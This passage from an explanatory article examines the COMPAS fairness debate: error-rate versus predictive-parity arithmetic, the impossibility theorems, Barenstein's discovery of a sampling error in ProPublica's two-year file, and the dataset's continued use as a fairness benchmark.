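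A higher cutoff would also miss more people who are later arrested. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) found large differences in error rates at the higher cutoff as well. She noted that such a high cutoff is hard to reconcile with research estimating that a false negative costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive. Those estimates also conflict with Larson's view that the justice system should worry most about false positives.

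### What the likelihood ratios mean

The table contradicts one claim in ProPublica's technical reply, that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with a higher score. ProPublica drew this conclusion from the positive likelihood ratio, which is the share of future arrestees who score higher risk divided by the false positive rate. The ratio is 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants.

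A likelihood ratio is the factor by which a higher-risk score changes the odds of a new arrest. Multiplying it by the prior odds, which are the odds for the whole group before anyone looks at the score, gives the odds for people with that score.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of a new arrest | 1,901 / 1,795 = 1.059 | 966 / 1,488 = 0.649 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.606 | 2.229 |
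| Odds after a higher-risk score | 1.70 | 1.45 |
| The same odds as a probability | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with higher scores, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be arrested again, as ProPublica's own methodology had reported. A higher score raises the odds of rearrest by a larger factor for white defendants, but their odds start lower. ProPublica had cited the likelihood ratios because they do not depend on the base rate, but for the same reason they cannot show which defendants are more likely to reoffend.

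### Why both sets of figures can be right

Chouldechova showed that the error rates and the predictive value are tied together by the base rate, *p*:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value. The formula can be derived by counting defendants. Of the 1,901 black defendants with a new arrest, the score correctly flagged 72 percent, or 1,369. There were 0.588 false flags for every correct one, or 805 in total. Dividing 805 by the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest gives a false positive rate of about 45 percent.

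| | p / (1 − p) | (1 − PPV) / PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 44.8% |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 23.5% |

The false positive rates in the first column differ because the two groups' base rates differ. If a score has the same predictive value for two groups with different base rates, it cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate for both, unless it produces no false positives. If COMPAS had had the whole sample's predictive value (61 percent) and false negative rate (37 percent) for each group, the false positive rates would still have been 42 percent for black defendants and 26 percent for white defendants, a gap of 16 points instead of the actual 21.

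If the score had kept its predictive value of 63 percent for black defendants but matched the 23.5 percent false positive rate for white defendants, it would have missed 62 percent of the black defendants who were arrested again, instead of 28 percent.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities, with no cutoff. They considered three conditions:

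- Calibration: among people in either group who receive a score of, say, 30 percent, 30 percent reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. To see why, let *x* be the average score of people who don't reoffend and *y* the average score of people who do. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate *p*, so p = (1 − p)x + py, or p(1 − y + x) = x. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but *p* is not, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base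 rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a human judge's estimates.

Giving up predictive parity makes it possible to equalize the error rates. ProPublica's December article reported that Chouldechova had reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often for both races. The predictive value stayed at 59 percent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 percent for black defendants. A higher-risk label would then have meant a greater chance of arrest for a black defendant than for a white one, so a judge who knew this would have had a reason to treat the same label differently by race.

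A more accurate score could still reduce both kinds of error for everyone, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that reducing false positives does not necessarily mean accepting more false negatives.

### The argument against judging fairness by error rates

The incompatibility results do not establish which measure should matter, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly declined to recommend one. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argued that differences in error rates are a poor sign of discrimination. In their view, a fair decision-maker estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies one threshold to everybody. Even with the same threshold for everyone, a group with a larger share of people above it will usually have a higher false positive rate.

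They also showed that the false positive rate can change for reasons unrelated to how anyone is treated. If prosecutors began charging low-level drug crimes that mostly involve black people, and judges released these low-risk defendants before trial, the policy would hurt black communities but lower the black false positive rate. In the Broward table, adding 1,000 black defendants with low scores and no new arrest would cut that rate from 45 to 29 percent, though the same 805 people would still be false positives.

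Forcing the false positive rates to be equal can also do harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent rearrest from the Broward data and assumed that 25 percent was the right threshold for detention. Equalizing the rates would require thresholds of 17 percent for one race and 31 percent for the other. Their text assigns the lower threshold to black defendants, but their discussion and the arithmetic both require it to apply to white defendants. Judges would then detain some white defendants below the 25 percent threshold and release some black defendants above it. Much of the resulting crime would fall on black communities.

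Their argument does not prove Northpointe right, because predictive values also depend on how risk is distributed within each group. They also think calibration is not enough. A bank that judged applicants only by zip code, ignoring their incomes and credit histories, could produce calibrated scores and still deny loans to creditworthy black applicants. Their own standard depends on accurate risk estimates, which are hard to obtain if police arrest black people more often than white people for the same conduct. They acknowledge this problem and consider it less serious for violent crime.

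### Arithmetic and judgment

The counts, the likelihood-ratio calculation and the incompatibility results are arithmetic that both sides can accept. Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Whether the error-rate gap is unfair depends on whether a black defendant who will not reoffend can legitimately complain that he is more likely to get a higher score than a similar white defendant, when the reason is that more people in his group get arrested. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who helped develop the equal-error-rate standard, told ProPublica that without it one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". Corbett-Davies and Goel would reply that the same threshold applied to both defendants.

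ProPublica never said clearly whether it was claiming that COMPAS was statistically biased, or that it was unfair even if it was not. On GitHub, abegong asked Larson which he meant. Larson told him to look more closely at the published articles, and abegong answered that he had read them all more than once and none defined "bias".

The tables support a claim that the errors burden black and white defendants unequally. They do not alone support a claim of statistical bias against black defendants, since black defendants with higher-risk scores were arrested again at least as often as white defendants with such scores. Chouldechova showed how to measure the unequal burden. If a higher-risk score always adds a fixed penalty, the average difference between black and white defendants who do not reoffend is that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. For a penalty of 30 extra days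 in jail, the difference would be 6.4 days. If the score were used to offer drug treatment or job training, the same gap could be an advantage to black defendants. Broward used the score for pretrial release, but the tables do not record what judges decided.

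## The released files: a sampling error and a second life as a benchmark

ProPublica posted its data and code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, which let others check its work. The release includes a notebook that shows the code beside its results, and spreadsheet files extracted from the compas.db database. ProPublica called the database the main dataset and the rest "other files as needed for the analysis". Most later researchers have used one of those other files, the two-year file, because it has one row per person and a ready-made column for two-year recidivism.

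Critics soon reanalyzed the released data. Northpointe had done so by July 2016, and Flores and colleagues published their own regressions later that year. Without the files, they could have disputed only ProPublica's reasoning. Neither noticed that the two-year file wrongly included about a thousand people.

### The missing cutoff

Barenstein found the error in 2019 by plotting how many people in the file were screened each week. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody screened after 1 April 2014 could be followed for a full two years. In his charts, the screening dates of people with no new arrest correctly stop at 1 April 2014, but those of people with a new arrest continue to the end of December 2014.

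The sampling error arose because ProPublica required two years out of custody only for people with no new arrest. It kept anyone arrested again within two years, regardless of when they were screened.

Suppose jail staff screen only two men on 16 June 2014. Police arrest one for burglary in February 2015, so he goes into the file as a two-year recidivist. The other has no new arrest by 1 April 2016, but ProPublica drops him because only twenty-one and a half months have passed since his screening. The file then shows a recidivism rate of 100 percent for people screened that day, although only one of the two men was arrested again.

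The file contains 998 people screened in the last nine months of 2014, and all of them likewise had a new arrest. By Barenstein's count, ProPublica started with 10,331 usable pretrial records and dropped 3,115 of the 6,858 people with no new arrest, but only 2 of the 3,473 people with one, both of whom had no score category. Barenstein could not tell whether ProPublica had intended the rule or made a coding mistake.

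### What the correction changes

Barenstein's correction was to remove everyone screened after 1 April 2014. The false negative rates by race below are calculated from his counts.

| | ProPublica's two-year file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| New arrest within two years | 3,251 | 2,253 |
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Positive predictive value, everyone | 61% | 52% |
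| Positive predictive value, black defendants | 63% | 55% |
| Positive predictive value, white defendants | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate, black defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate, black defendants | 28.0% | 27.9% |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 47.7% | 48.8% |

The false positive rates cannot change, because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate was 38 percent among the 998 extra people and 37 percent among the others, so removing the extra people barely changes it. The positive predictive value changes because it is calculated from both people who had a new arrest and people who did not. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, the number with a new arrest falls from 2,035 to 1,412, while the number without one stays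 at 1,282.

ProPublica's main finding, the gap in error rates, therefore still holds. The sampling error matters more for ProPublica's critics, who relied on predictive values. Northpointe's figures for black and white defendants are both too high and too close together. With the corrected counts, the gap between them grows from 3.8 to 6.0 percentage points, plus or minus 4.4, so it is no longer borderline. Predictive values were less equal than Northpointe believed, but the difference still counts against ProPublica's thesis, because white defendants with higher-risk scores were less likely to be rearrested than black defendants with such scores.

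The rearrest rates that Flores and colleagues reported for each score category are also too high, including the rate of slightly more than half for medium scores. When Barenstein redrew another group's chart of the scores, people with a new arrest began to outnumber those without one at a score of about 5 in the original file and almost 7 in the corrected one. People with medium scores are therefore less likely than not to be arrested again, which strengthens the objection to counting a medium score as a prediction of reoffending.

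Overall accuracy barely moves, from 65.4 to 65.8 percent, but it looks much less impressive beside the new base rate. Someone who predicted that nobody would be arrested again would have been right 55 percent of the time in the original file and 64 percent of the time in the corrected one. With ProPublica's cutoff, COMPAS beats that rule by only two points. (The rule would be useless to a judge, of course, since it flags no one.)

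The correction is slightly rough because ProPublica dropped people with no new arrest if they had spent too long in custody, but did not apply this test to people who were rearrested. Barenstein tried an earlier cutoff of 15 January 2014 to reduce the imbalance and got a base rate of 36.3 percent, almost the same as the first corrected rate. A survival analysis of all 10,331 people, which uses whatever follow-up each person has, gave a two-year rate of 34 percent.

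The sampling error affects ProPublica's logistic regressions, whose sample comes from the two-year file, but not its Cox regressions, which did not require two years of follow-up. Barenstein did not rerun the logistic regressions, so his paper does not show how much correcting the error would change the race coefficient.

### Wrong ages, a misleading file and real names

ProPublica calculated ages as of April 2016, when it collected the data, instead of at the screening. Barenstein wrote that some people could be up to two years younger than the file states, but for those screened in January 2013 the error is about three years. A man who was 23 at his screening that month would be listed as 26 and fall into ProPublica's 25-to-45 group. This error matters because age was the strongest predictor of a higher score in ProPublica's regression.

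ProPublica made a separate error in the file for two-year violent recidivism by leaving out everyone whose new arrest was for a nonviolent offense. It should have kept them as people with no violent arrest. Without them, any violent recidivism rate calculated from the file is too high. ProPublica's own error tables for violence used a larger sample, which it did not release as a ready-made file, although others can reconstruct it. Both the file and the larger sample also lack the April 2014 cutoff.

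The files also identify people. The column headings printed in *Replicating Propublica’s COMPAS Audit*, a teaching notebook, include first name, last name and date of birth. According to the *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet*, a standardized description of the data, nobody notified the defendants or asked for their consent, and ProPublica did not specify a license or terms of use.

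Although the information came from public records, downloading thousands of names with their risk scores is different from finding one person's case on a county website. If a court later sealed someone's record, copies of the file would still contain it. ProPublica had a reason to include names, since others need them to check how it matched scores to criminal records. Researchers testing statistical methods do not need names, and a second version without them would have served these researchers just as well.

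### Eighty-one papers, and more since

The two-year file became a benchmark, a shared dataset on which researchers compare methods. Few of the people who now use the data are studying Broward County. Computer scientists who design methods for making predictions fairer need data to test them on, and ProPublica's free files included race, a real risk score and a later outcome.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, by Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), gives the best count of how often fairness research uses COMPAS. They searched seven major conferences and several specialist workshops from 2014 to June 2021 for titles containing words such as "fair", "bias" and "discrimination", and found 558 relevant articles. COMPAS appeared in 81, about one in seven. Only Adult, a set of American census survey responses from 1994 that researchers use to predict income, was more common, with 118. German Credit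 came third with 35, and more than 100 of the datasets appeared only once. The count leaves out journals and any article without one of the search words in its title, so total use was higher.

The data were still in regular use in late 2026. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) tested a way of choosing among prediction models as new cases arrive, balancing accuracy against the gap between groups. For COMPAS they applied ProPublica's filters and kept the 5,278 black and white defendants, the same number Flores and colleagues had used ten years earlier. They reported that 47.1 percent of defendants in their test data had reoffended. Barenstein's rate for black and white defendants together is 47 percent before his correction and 38 percent after, so Kher and colleagues evidently used the uncorrected file.

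Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, used 6,172 defendants, exactly the number ProPublica's filters leave from the uncorrected file, so here the sample size is enough to identify the file. *Fair Bubble Sort* (2026) used all 7,214 rows and ranked people by decile score, with age as the protected characteristic. Its ranking does not use later arrests, so the inflated base rate does not affect it directly, but it includes the 998 extra people, and the ages may be wrong.

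The sampling error may not matter much for comparing methods. If two methods are trained on a file with too many recidivists, the one that performs better could easily perform better on the corrected file too. The error matters more when someone reads a result as a fact about defendants, such as how likely a person with a given record is to be arrested again.

### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

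Correcting the sample cannot fix the outcome variable, which records arrests rather than offenses. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* states in a footnote that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes.

If police caught black and white offenders equally often, the missing offenses would lower both groups' recorded rates without favoring either, but nobody knows whether they did. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020), Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Max G'Sell varied their assumptions about how arrest differs from offending in each group and found that even small biases could call a fairness analysis into question.

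A fairly modest difference between black and white defendants in the chance of getting caught would be enough to remove the gap in predictive values, and a larger one would reverse it. In the corrected Broward counts, 330 white defendants with higher-risk scores had a new arrest and 349 did not. If 41 of those 349 had committed an offense without being caught, and no black defendants had, the white predictive value would rise from 49 to 55 percent and match the black one. The assumption about black defendants is unrealistic, but only the difference between the groups matters.

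The court records cover only Broward County, so they can miss a defendant's earlier or later arrests elsewhere. Barenstein says that Rudin and colleagues noticed people with high scores, no recorded prior offenses and a nonviolent current charge, and suspected that ProPublica's data lacked part of their criminal history. A model trained on the file would learn from the incomplete record.

### The trouble with testing out of context

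Michelle Bao and colleagues made the broadest criticism in *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), arguing that computer scientists were using risk assessment data as generic test material, with little attention to how the criminal justice system had produced the data or what decisions the predictions would inform. One coauthor was Sarah Desmarais, whose review of American risk tools ProPublica had cited in 2016.

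Narla's paper includes an example of how small groups in the COMPAS data can mislead someone who knows only the dataset's name and column headings. Narla tested a method that sets separate decision thresholds by group to equalize the rates at which a model flags them. With six racial groups, the method appeared to widen the largest gap between groups for two of the three models. But the test set of 1,235 people included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the measure compares the most and least favored groups however small they are. When Narla left out those eight people, the method narrowed the gap for all three models.

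*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* makes a more basic mistake by describing ProPublica's release as the training dataset of COMPAS, the data used to build the tool. Northpointe developed COMPAS years before anyone scored these defendants, and Barenstein notes that its development data are not public. The article also attributes 79 percent of the bias to the dataset and 21 percent to the model, but those shares describe a regression model made for the article, not Northpointe's formula. The article's 60,789 observations, evidently from the raw score file, include scores for violence and failure to appear as well as recidivism.

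Fabris and colleagues similarly questioned whether the three most popular datasets, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, are suitable as general-purpose tests of fairness. They cited contrived prediction tasks, noisy data, serious coding mistakes and the datasets' age.

### Reasons to keep using it, and the alternatives

Researchers have decent reasons to continue using the data. If a new method runs on the same data as dozens of older ones, readers can compare the results. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) used COMPAS for roughly this reason. It used the version packaged with AI Fairness 360, a software toolkit that prepares the data in a standard way, so that others could reproduce the experiments. The paper uses the data partly to confirm a mathematical identity relating accuracy to several measures of unfairness. An identity holds in any dataset, so a faulty sample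 doesn't affect that check.

Broward judges saw the COMPAS scores, and people still disagree about whether they were fair, whereas nobody was ever jailed because of a census income prediction like those made with Adult. When ProPublica published the files, no other recent public dataset combined COMPAS scores with what the defendants did afterward, according to the COMPAS datasheet. The files remain the obvious source for studying how the score worked in Broward County, provided that the researcher corrects them.

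The main correction is one line of code that drops everyone screened after 1 April 2014. A paper that uses the two-year file should at least report its base rate, so that readers can tell whether the cutoff was applied. A rate near 45 percent for the whole file, or 47 percent for black and white defendants, means it was not. Rudin and colleagues rebuilt their dataset from ProPublica's original database and posted it on GitHub. Barenstein thought they might have avoided the sampling error this way, though they did not point it out.

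Researchers testing general methods can use other datasets. Fabris and colleagues documented 226 datasets and the tasks each one suits. The Adult dataset has a newer counterpart, ACSIncome, built from a 2018 survey. Kher and colleagues used both in their main experiments and put COMPAS in an appendix. A similar replacement for COMPAS would be harder to make, because someone would have to obtain another jurisdiction's scores and match them to court and jail records, as ProPublica did.

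Simson and colleagues (2025) took a broader approach with FairGround, a collection of datasets annotated for fairness research. Narla's study loaded three of its eight evaluations from FairGround. Narla disclosed that two of the eight used the same law school data, so the study had seven independent sources. A larger collection reduces researchers' dependence on the Broward County data, but they still have to find out where each dataset came from and who is in it.
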